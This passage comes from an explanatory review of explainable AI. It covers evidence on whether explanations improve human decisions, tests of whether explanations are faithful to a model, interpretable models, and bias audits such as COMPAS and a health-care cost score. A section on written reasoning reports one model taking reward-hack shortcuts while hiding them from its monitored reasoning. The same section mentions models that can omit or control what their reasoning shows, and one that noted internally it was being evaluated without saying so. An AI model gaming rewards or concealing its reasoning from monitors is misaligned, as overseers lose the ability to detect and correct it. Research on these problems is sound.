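| People who got advice without an explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, these differences would be about 5 points and 1 point. A randomly chosen person with explained advice would outscore a randomly chosen person with no advice about 64 times in 100, but would outscore someone with unexplained advice only 52 or 53 times. The benefit in the first row comes mostly from the advice, so quoting that row alone overstates the effect of explanations. The studies of trust that Atf and Lewis pooled imply a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, although not all of those studies were experiments.

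Even the small gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment for faults that could distort its result, such as failing to report how people were assigned to groups or dropping participants afterwards. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the four experiments at high risk of such distortion, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in the 17 at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Without the four high-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The interval for the low-risk experiments, −0.04 to 0.14, is consistent with a small average benefit but makes a large one unlikely.

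Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), covered 14 papers and had nearly the opposite ranking, with examples at 0.18, counterfactuals at 0.17 and feature attributions at 0.06. The differences between types are therefore probably mostly noise. The overall estimate was 0.09 in both versions, but the additional experiments in the later one narrowed the interval enough to exclude zero.

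These categories may also be too broad to separate useful explanations from useless ones. Marks on a brain scan and a list of influential words can both be feature attributions, but only the marks give a reader much to check. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same type could help in one experiment and hinder in another.

### How much the experiments differ

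Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had reached a similar result with only nine articles. Explained advice improved decisions by 0.59 compared with no advice, but by only 0.07 compared with unexplained advice, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The comparison with unexplained advice included 999 participants.

The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new experiment of this kind would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of accuracy were 10 percentage points, a bank that added explanations could expect anything from about 6 fewer correct decisions in 100 to about 7 more.

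Two experiments by Yasmeen Alufaisan and colleagues, which Schemmer and colleagues included, show that results can differ even with the same kind of explanation. Participants saw a model's prediction, and some also saw a rule that explained it. When they predicted whether defendants would reoffend, people who saw the rule were right 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 63.9 percent for those who saw only the prediction. When they predicted whether someone had a high income, the rule seemed to help (73 percent compared with 70 percent), though a gap that small could be chance.

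Most experiments in Haag's larger collection seem to agree better than this. Chance would not explain about half of the variation between its results, but removing five unusual comparisons out of 68 cut that share to 15 percent and left the average at 0.10. Most explanations seem to do very little, and a few help or harm a lot. Those few may be the most informative for designers, so they deserve study even if they distort the average.

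The kind of data may matter too. Schemmer and colleagues found that explained advice beat no advice by 0.72 when people judged texts, but by only 0.01 when they judged tables of facts about a person. The result for tables is discouraging for banks, whose models mostly use such data, but it came from just two articles. It also measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation, so it can't show whether explanations work worse with tables, because the advice itself may not have helped.

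### Why accuracy can't show which harm has changed

All these figures measure accuracy, which combines under-use and misuse in a single number. Suppose a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right in 80 of them. She follows 80 percent of the model's right recommendations, or 64, and half of its 20 wrong ones. Because each decision has only two possible answers, she is also right in the 10 cases where she rejects a wrong recommendation, so her accuracy is 74 percent.

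The bank then adds explanations that make her follow the model more often, whether it is right or wrong. She now follows 90 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong advice, so she gets 72 decisions right by following the model and 8 by rejecting its advice, for a total of 80. Her accuracy rises by 6 points, but she accepts 12 wrong recommendations instead of 10. The table compares this with two other effects that explanations might have.

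| | Right advice rejected (under-use) | Wrong advice accepted (misuse) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16 | 10 | 74 |
| She follows 90% of right and 60% of wrong advice | 8 | 12 | 80 |
| She follows 80% of right and 20% of wrong advice | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| She follows 85% of right and 70% of wrong advice | 12 | 14 | 74 |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy, although misuse rises in one and falls by more than half in the other. In the last row, explanations reduced under-use and increased misuse by the same amount, so accuracy did not change. An experiment that reported only accuracy would not show these effects. Bansal and colleagues found opposite effects of this kind where the average did not change.

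The pattern in the second row is general. Let $p$ be the share of the model's advice that is right, $r$ the share of right advice that the officer follows, and $w$ the share of wrong advice that she follows. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,r + (1-p)(1-w)$$

If an explanation raises both $r$ and $w$ by $d$, accuracy changes by $(2p-1)\,d$, which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. In the example, the gain is $0.6 \times 0.1$, or 6 points. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy even if it gives users no clue about which advice is wrong.

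*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sets out this relationship and warns against reporting accuracy alone. Reporting only how often people follow the advice is also inadequate, because someone who follows two thirds of the advice from a model that is right two thirds of the time could be right in every case or in only a third of them (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the loss from following advice too often or too rarely overall separately from the loss from failing to tell one case from another.

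Few experiments show that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of cases people handled correctly by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues found some form of appropriate reliance in only one of the nine articles they reviewed, a study by Zana Buçinca and others in which people judged the fat content of meals from photographs. Showing people similar meals helped them spot the AI's mistakes, although they preferred and trusted rule-based explanations.

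### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

An officer who scores 80 with a model that would score 80 by itself has added nothing to its accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore uses a harder test. Across 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone (the model deciding without a person) and the two together, it compares the combination with whichever did better alone.

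The combination of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both.

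| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That would explain both rows, but they did not test it. If they are right, the people who know least about a task most need help spotting a model's mistakes, but are also least able to judge whether an explanation gives a good reason.

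Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on dividing the work so that the person and the AI each do the parts they are better at. Their evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's because it comes largely from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks and models. Their evidence for dividing the work is also limited, since only three of the experiments involved it.

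In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, using AI agents to find and read experiments from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone, so the problem remains with newer models.

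In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more in experiments that provided explanations. This does not necessarily contradict Haag, because the comparison is with people who had no AI, so the gain includes the value of the advice. The experiments with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for new experiments.

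### Short tasks without feedback

Most of this evidence comes from people who had little chance to learn how much to rely on the model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told them which of their answers were right.

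When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback may help because people who learn the right answers can discover what an explanation looks like when the model is wrong. But no experiment had varied the feedback itself, and only 24 results came from people who had both, so something else about those studies could account for the difference.

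The pooled analyses also leave out much relevant work. Haag assessed 444 articles in full and excluded 101 that did not measure how well people did the task and 82 that had no suitable comparison group. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice in one condition can affect the next. This precaution is sensible, but it rules out designs like that of the brain-scan study, in which annotations reduced under-use. Estimates such as the price of a flat are also left out, as is the time people spend, which matters to a bank if explanations slow each decision.

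The feedback result may be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory. An experimenter can reveal the right answer after every case, but a loan officer waits years to learn whether a borrower repays. She never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid, so she gets no feedback when a wrongly low score leads her to refuse a good applicant.

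## Tests of whether explanations are true of the model

An explanation that doesn't depend on the model can't help anyone judge the model. Yet most of the experiments on people's decisions measured what people did with explanations, not whether the explanations were true of the model. Some of the explanations could not have been true of it, such as the arguments a researcher wrote to support wrong answers to logic questions.

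Suppose one in five of the models on sale to banks relies on an application's reference number, which has nothing to do with repayment. A bank buys one of these models, and every explanation it sees mentions only income and debt. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the bank's model has the flaw is

$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(E \mid F)\,P(F) + P(E \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

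Here $F$ means the model has the flaw, and $E$ means the explanations mention only income and debt. If the explanation method produces $E$ for every sound model but for only 5 percent of flawed ones, observing $E$ lowers the chance that the model is flawed from 20 percent to about 1 percent. If the method produces $E$ for every model, the chance stays at 20 percent.

A bank's loan officer may still react to an explanation that would be the same for any model. She may follow the model more often, trust it less, or stop worrying about bias. But because her reaction doesn't depend on how the model works, it reduces a harm only by luck.

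An explanation that misdescribes how the model works can still help in a single case. For example, a mark on a brain scan may happen to show a doctor where there is bleeding. But such an explanation gives the doctor no reason to trust or distrust the model with the next patient.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness only on models small enough to read. Other researchers have tested explanations of complex models by damaging a model to see whether its explanations change, or by planting a flaw to see whether the explanations reveal it.

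### One input, opposite weights

LIME fits a simple model to a complex one near a single case, so someone has to decide how near. In an appendix, Wachter and colleagues show that this choice can reverse the explanation even if the model has only one input. They fitted straight lines to a curve of scores, all centred on the same point but over different ranges, and the line rose or fell depending on the range.

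A simple formula behaves the same way. Suppose the score is $x^3 - 3x$ and a person's input is $x = 0$. The straight line that best fits the scores between $-a$ and $a$, counting all points equally, has a slope of $0.6a^2 - 3$.

| Range of inputs | Slope of the best line |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2.4 |
| −2.24 to 2.24 | 0 |
| −3 to 3 | +2.4 |

Each line is the best fit for its range, yet as the input rises, the score falls along the first line, stays the same along the second, and rises along the third. Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to directing a driver who wants to go north. Pointing north is enough for a short trip, but on a long one the driver may do better to ignore the compass and join the main road network.

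Wachter and colleagues then imagined a person who wanted to lower her score to −10. The line that fitted the curve most closely around her position predicted that an input of −2.5 would give that score, but the real score there was 91.5. Two other lines implied that no score except 0 was possible. A fourth put the answer near 0.9, which was a local peak. A counterfactual search gave the right answer, 2.15. They add that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the slope around her own position.

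They chose the curve to make this point and did not measure how often real models bend so sharply. If a model's score rises steadily with income, the weight on income is the same over any range. But a person who sees only a list of weights can't tell whether they would change over a different range, so the list is incomplete unless it states the range it covers.

### Explanations that outlast the model

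A saliency map is a feature attribution for images that highlights the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that some of these maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the model or its training data. A convincing map may therefore reflect what is in the picture rather than what the model relies on.

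"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether a map reflects what a network has learned. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network can only guess about new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

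The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, the method that later helped people most in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. Guided Backpropagation failed. It calculates a gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network. In the first test, its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. In the second, its map of a handwritten zero changed but still marked most of the digit as relevant.

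Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can also mislead. In one example, the shape of a bird remained visible on the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original. The loan formula with two weights shows how this can happen. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, weights of 2 and −3 give contributions of 60 and −15. Random weights of −1 and 4 give −30 and 20. Income makes the larger contribution in size both times because 30 is larger than 5, and a chart of sizes alone would hide the change in both signs.

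A method that fails these tests can't help anyone find faults in a model. Passing them proves much less, because a map of random dots would also change and so pass.

The results also depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. In a picture with a single object, outlining everything may give the same result as outlining only what matters, which could be why the method did worse in the original test.

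Researchers still use the first test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to produce its own maps, and randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal.

### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

An engineer checking a new model may have no clue as obvious as the snow in the husky study. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would alert a hypothetical engineer given a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag in the image.

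They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a false clue to one class of pictures. The clue was a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the clue, they calculated

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x^{+}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

$x$ is a picture without the clue, $x^{+}$ is the same picture with it, $f$ is the network's prediction, and $j$ is the class that had the clue in training. If a network places 200 untagged hand X-rays in the older age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to the youngest group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every clue and class.

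When the researchers knew which clue to look for, feature attributions could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they compared explanations of clean pictures from flawed and normal networks, no method reliably revealed the flaw, because a map can hardly highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. If one X-ray in 200 has the tag and an engineer examines 20 at random, she has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. The attributions also raised false alarms, suggesting that normal networks relied on clues they did not use.

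Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw a saliency map, a concept-based explanation or the most influential training pictures. None of the explanations helped people who had not heard about possible false clues. Only the concept-based explanation helped those who had, and only with visible clues.

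Once the engineer suspects the tag, she can test it without an explanation by adding it to clean X-rays and checking whether the model's answers change. The spurious score is based on the same test. Explanations would be most useful for pointing out problems she doesn't already suspect, but they did worst at this.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on clues that nobody knows about in advance, and argues, more optimistically, that some types may be effective.

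### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to the model.

Rudin argues that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. This is too strong as a general rule, since people use many instruments that are sometimes wrong. The argument is more convincing for a refused applicant, who gets one explanation and can't tell whether it is wrong.

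The argument also applies only to explanations that imitate the model. A bank can confirm a counterfactual by running the altered application through the model. A counterfactual can therefore be exactly true, although it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may not be enough when people need to understand how a system works.

Saliency maps can also leave out too much, as they did when Colin and colleagues tested people on two species of fox. Rudin shows a picture whose maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

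Her best evidence that simple models can be accurate comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate the chance of a new arrest, needs more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin reports that three rules predict as accurately. They predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

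Entering fewer facts also leads to fewer typing errors. If each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge could also see at once that the three rules ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

She adds that interpretable models can lead to better accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the models' results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

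These examples use tables of meaningful facts, and Abgrall and colleagues also found that simpler medical models lost little accuracy on such data. Images are harder for simple models. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have a large advantage there, but says that developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. The image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* is one attempt to do this. Its maps come from the model itself, but even a faithful map of this kind shows only where in the image the evidence is.

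Text is even harder, because a short list of rules cannot summarise a contract or answer open questions. In practice, avoiding a black box for such tasks usually means doing without a model.

### Reasoning that language models write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like an explanation, but the model produces it the same way as any other text, and it may leave out what determined the answer. Readers can still check the argument, as the students could in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with logic questions, but they can't use it to discover a cause it omits.

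An accident at Google shows how training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

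According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

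If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 89 of the first 100 would have appeared in the model's reasoning, but only 80 of the later 126. Someone who counted only the ones that appeared there would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google analysed one small run that was not used in any model it released, and the figures may not apply to other models. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

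Other measurements from 2026 suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a test of this ability, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. Both abilities make it easier for a model to omit the real reason for an answer, though they don't show how often this happens.

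### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of the text it produces. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how they work together. Lindsey, a member of the team, reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

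Researchers disagree about whether the original aim was realistic. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave because the field started from a flawed assumption. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues the opposite. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same unit, partly because a famous unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing to weak tools and faults in the design of early networks. In the last layer of one such network, almost no units were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99 percent were.

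Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each unit responds to does not by itself explain why a network gave a particular answer, which may depend on thousands of units at once. A loan officer could not follow an explanation involving that many units, just as they could not interpret the weights directly.

Translating activations into ordinary language has been more productive. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models. The first turns activations $h$ into a written description $V(h)$. The second, $R$, is trained to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $R(V(h))$, which penalizes descriptions that leave out important information.

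However, training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable to people. The two models could develop wording that works for them but misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so the researchers knew the right answer. The agents did better with the descriptions than without them.

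Tools for reading activations can contain errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on a tool that identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The original version averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added mostly noise. A new version that discards the worst positions more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

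Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

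## Audits of bias: can explanations reveal discrimination?

Auditors found the best-known cases of bias in deployed models by comparing outcomes across large groups of people, not by reading explanations of single outputs. An explanation can reveal discrimination if the model uses race or sex directly and the explanation mentions it. But a model can treat groups unequally without using either, and in that case even an accurate explanation may look harmless.

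### How a model comes to repeat bias

The simplest way for a model to become biased is to learn from unfair decisions, which it will then copy. It may also widen the gap between groups. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* describes a loan model trained on data in which 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women got loans. On a test set, the model gave loans to 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women. A cut-off can widen the gap in this way. If certain men have an estimated 55 percent chance of a loan and similar women have a 45 percent chance, a model that approves everyone above 50 percent will accept all of those men and none of the women.

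Bias can also enter through the target, the quantity a model predicts. A bank wants to know who is creditworthy and an employer wants to know who will work well, but neither has a record of exactly that, so they train models to predict something they have recorded. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues give several examples in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Credit models predict outcomes related to income, which reflect unequal pay and employment. Hiring models predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect supervisors' prejudices. Policing models predict recorded crime, and police record more crime where they look harder.

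Leaving race out of a model's inputs doesn't prevent discrimination, because other inputs can stand in for race. Suppose 80 percent of a city's Black applicants and 20 percent of its white applicants live in the north, and a model takes 10 points off an applicant's score for a northern address. Black applicants lose 8 points on average and white applicants lose 2, even though race isn't an input.

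People also cannot reliably identify the harmful inputs by judging which ones seem fair. Wachter and colleagues cite work by Nina Grgic-Hlaca and others, who built models mainly from inputs that people considered fair. The resulting models were slightly more racially biased and also less accurate.

### A health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial models to choose patients. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model in 2019, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided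 whether to enrol them.

At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To estimate how this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

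The developer had excluded race from the inputs. The problem was the target, the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to causes for this gap such as poor transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

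Accurate predictions did not prevent discrimination, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a year's care costs $3,000 per condition for white patients and $2,400 for Black patients, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted annual cost of at least $12,000. Black patients then need five conditions to qualify, while white patients need four, even if the model predicts every patient's costs exactly.

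Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients that each model put in its top 3 percent.

| Target | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
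| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model did best on its own target, but the differences in performance were modest. The Black share nearly doubled.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the original score, but they barely did. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band of scores would have produced 26.9 percent.

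A feature attribution might have shown one of these doctors that her patient scored low because he had few procedures and low bills last year, which would have been true and sounded reasonable. A counterfactual might have helped more, because "he would qualify if his care had cost $4,000 more" is odd enough to make someone ask what the score measures. But a doctor with a few dozen patients still couldn't have seen from it that the score disadvantaged Black patients in particular. She would probably have learned more from a single line stating that the model predicted next year's spending than from either explanation.

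The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the developer and the researchers tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

The COMPAS score used in US courts led to a harder dispute. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters at the news organisation obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They matched the scores to criminal records and checked who was arrested again within two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk.

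| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, scored higher risk | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Of those with a new arrest, scored low risk | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Of those scored higher risk, had a new arrest | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It based its defence on the third row, arguing that a judge can read a higher-risk score in about the same way for Black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity.

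Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score usually can't satisfy both measures when the groups have different arrest rates. For any group,

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the share of the group with a new arrest. FPR (the false positive rate), FNR (the false negative rate) and PPV (the positive predictive value) are the first, second and third rows of the table. In these data $p$ is 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Suppose a score had a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 40 percent for both groups. The formula then gives an FPR of 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Most of the FPR gap that ProPublica found would therefore appear even in a score with equal PPV and FNR for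 both groups. Because $p$ differs between the groups, such a score could have equal FPRs only if it produced no false positives.

The gap can still do harm, even if arithmetic explains it. If a court held every defendant rated higher-risk for ten extra days, Black defendants who were not arrested again would be held for an average of 4.5 extra days, compared with 2.3 for white defendants who were not arrested again. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that a score can meet a given fairness criterion and still do disproportionate harm, depending on how courts use it.

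Both measures also use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing. COMPAS could then predict arrests fairly but crime unfairly, much as the health-care score was fair on cost but not on illness. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to check cost against blood tests, but nobody has an equivalent test for crimes that never led to an arrest.

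Secrecy did hinder ProPublica's audit. ProPublica noted that Northpointe didn't publish its calculations, so neither defendants nor the public could see what might be driving the disparity. The company disclosed only the basics, such as the formula's use of education and employment. ProPublica also estimated that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests. That estimate is less certain than the figures in the table. ProPublica sorted ages into three bands, and if COMPAS treats an 18-year-old quite differently from a 24-year-old, an effect of age could look like an effect of race. Anyone with the formula could determine whether this happened.

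The formula would not settle the main dispute, though, because Chouldechova's equation holds for readable scores too. The two measures would also conflict for the three short rules that Rudin offers as a substitute for COMPAS.

### A readable model that was still biased

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a June 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city chose an interpretable type of model and left out gender, nationality and age. In testing, the model still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. When the city tried the new version on real applications, it now wrongly flagged Dutch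 nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned the project.

Staff could read this model, but reading it did not tell them which group it would treat worse. Both times, they learned that by counting errors in each group. The second count also showed that a correction that had worked on old data failed on new applicants, which is why an audit before launch isn't enough.

### What a counterfactual can prove about race

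Wachter and colleagues give the clearest example of an explanation that reveals discrimination. Their neural network predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Models trained on these data tend to be biased against Black students. The researchers asked what would have to change about each of five students for the network to predict an average grade.

| Student | Predicted grade (average = 0) | Exam score | Closest change that gives an average prediction |
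|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 0.17 | 39.0 | Exam score of 34.0 |
| 2, white | 0.54 | 48.0 | Exam score of 32.4 |
| 3, Black | −0.77 | 28.0 | Exam score of 33.5, and white |
| 4, Black | −0.83 | 28.5 | Exam score of 35.8, and white |
| 5, white | −0.57 | 18.3 | Exam score of 34.9 |

The network codes race as 0 or 1, but the search at first returned meaningless values for it, such as 0.3 or −0.4. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at each value, and kept the result closer to the student's real data. The explanations for both Black students now included a change of race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race.

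The three white students' explanations don't mention race, yet they come from the same network. Student 5 would have learned nothing about the network's bias. Wachter and colleagues therefore conclude that the model's treatment of a person depends on race if a counterfactual changes that person's race. They draw no conclusion if race stays the same, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts that a decision depends on.

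A hypothetical law school admits anyone who scores at least 35 on an exam, but its model first secretly subtracts 5 points from every Black applicant's score. A white applicant with 33 needs two more points, and so does a Black applicant with 38, because the model counts her score as 33. If the search treats a two-point change in score as smaller than a change of race, the school will send both applicants the same letter: "You would have been admitted with two more points." Both letters are true, and the discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares them and sees that the white applicant needed 35 and the Black applicant needed 40.

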